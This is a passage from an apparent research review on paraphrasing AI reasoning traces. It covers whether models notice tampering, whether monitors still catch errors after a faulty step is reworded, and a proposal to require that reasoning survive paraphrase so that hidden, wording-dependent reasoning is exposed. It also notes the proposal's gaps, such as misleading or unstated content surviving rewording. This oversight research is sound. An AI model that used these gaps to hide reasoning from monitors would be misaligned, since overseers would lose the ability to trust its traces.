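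These results make it less likely that models in paraphrase experiments detect the tampering and deliberately change their behaviour. Unfamiliar text could still reduce accuracy, because it may shift a model's next-token probabilities even if the model answers "no" when asked whether the trace has changed. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare accuracy on paraphrases in a familiar style with accuracy on equally faithful paraphrases in an unusual style.

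### Whether a monitor can still find the error

Rewording could also affect whoever reads the trace. A monitor that has learned to associate errors with certain phrases might miss the same error when it is worded differently. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested this on 285 records by rewording the faulty step. GPT-4.1's accuracy went from 61.1% to 62.5%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 58.6% to 58.9%.

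With 285 records, those changes amount to about four more correct verdicts for GPT-4.1 and one more for Claude Sonnet 5. Chance could easily produce differences this small, so the monitors seem to respond mainly to the faulty step's content. However, we can't tell from the totals how many individual verdicts changed. The total would also have risen by one if rewording had corrected 21 verdicts and made 20 others wrong.

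The result concerns a different kind of robustness from the experiments on models' own reasoning. A model could depend on its exact phrasing even if a monitor can find its errors equally well in any wording. A monitor could also react to words like "Wait" that the model doesn't need.

### Making paraphrase a requirement

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* proposes requiring that a model's reasoning still work after it is paraphrased, which goes further than testing whether it does. Opaque serial depth is roughly the length of the longest series of dependent operations that a model can carry out without producing anything readable in between. The requirement would help to decide what counts as readable, because a passage that helps the model only in its original wording is helping in a way that a reader can't follow from its ordinary meaning.

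Researchers could impose the requirement by having a second model paraphrase each part of the trace while the first model is still working. A commenter on the Claude experiment suggested training the model under these conditions, so that it learns to solve problems despite the paraphrasing. Reworded text would then be familiar to the model, so any remaining drop in accuracy would be better evidence that the wording mattered. To isolate the effect of the rewording, researchers could train a second copy with the same interruptions but no paraphrasing.

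Paraphrasing errors would still be a problem in long traces, where they add up like a monitor's false alarms. If the paraphraser has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging something essential in each sentence, a trace of 144 sentences has about a 13% chance of at least one such error.

A model that checks its work would recover from some of these errors, but others would cause sound reasoning to fail the requirement. Repeated paraphrasing could also make the text drift, because the model tends to imitate the paraphraser's style and the paraphraser then rewrites the imitation.

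A trace could meet this requirement and still be dishonest or incomplete, because paraphrasing removes only what depends on the wording. A misleading statement is still misleading after rewording, and a consideration the model never wrote down is missing from every version. A model could also use a statement for something other than its ordinary meaning, and a faithful paraphrase would leave that use intact.

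Researchers also have to decide how much text to paraphrase at a time, which brings back the problem of where a step ends. Paraphrasing each line separately may split a derivation and distort its meaning. The paraphrase is more likely to be accurate if the paraphraser receives a complete argument, but then the model can rely on its own wording until the argument is finished.
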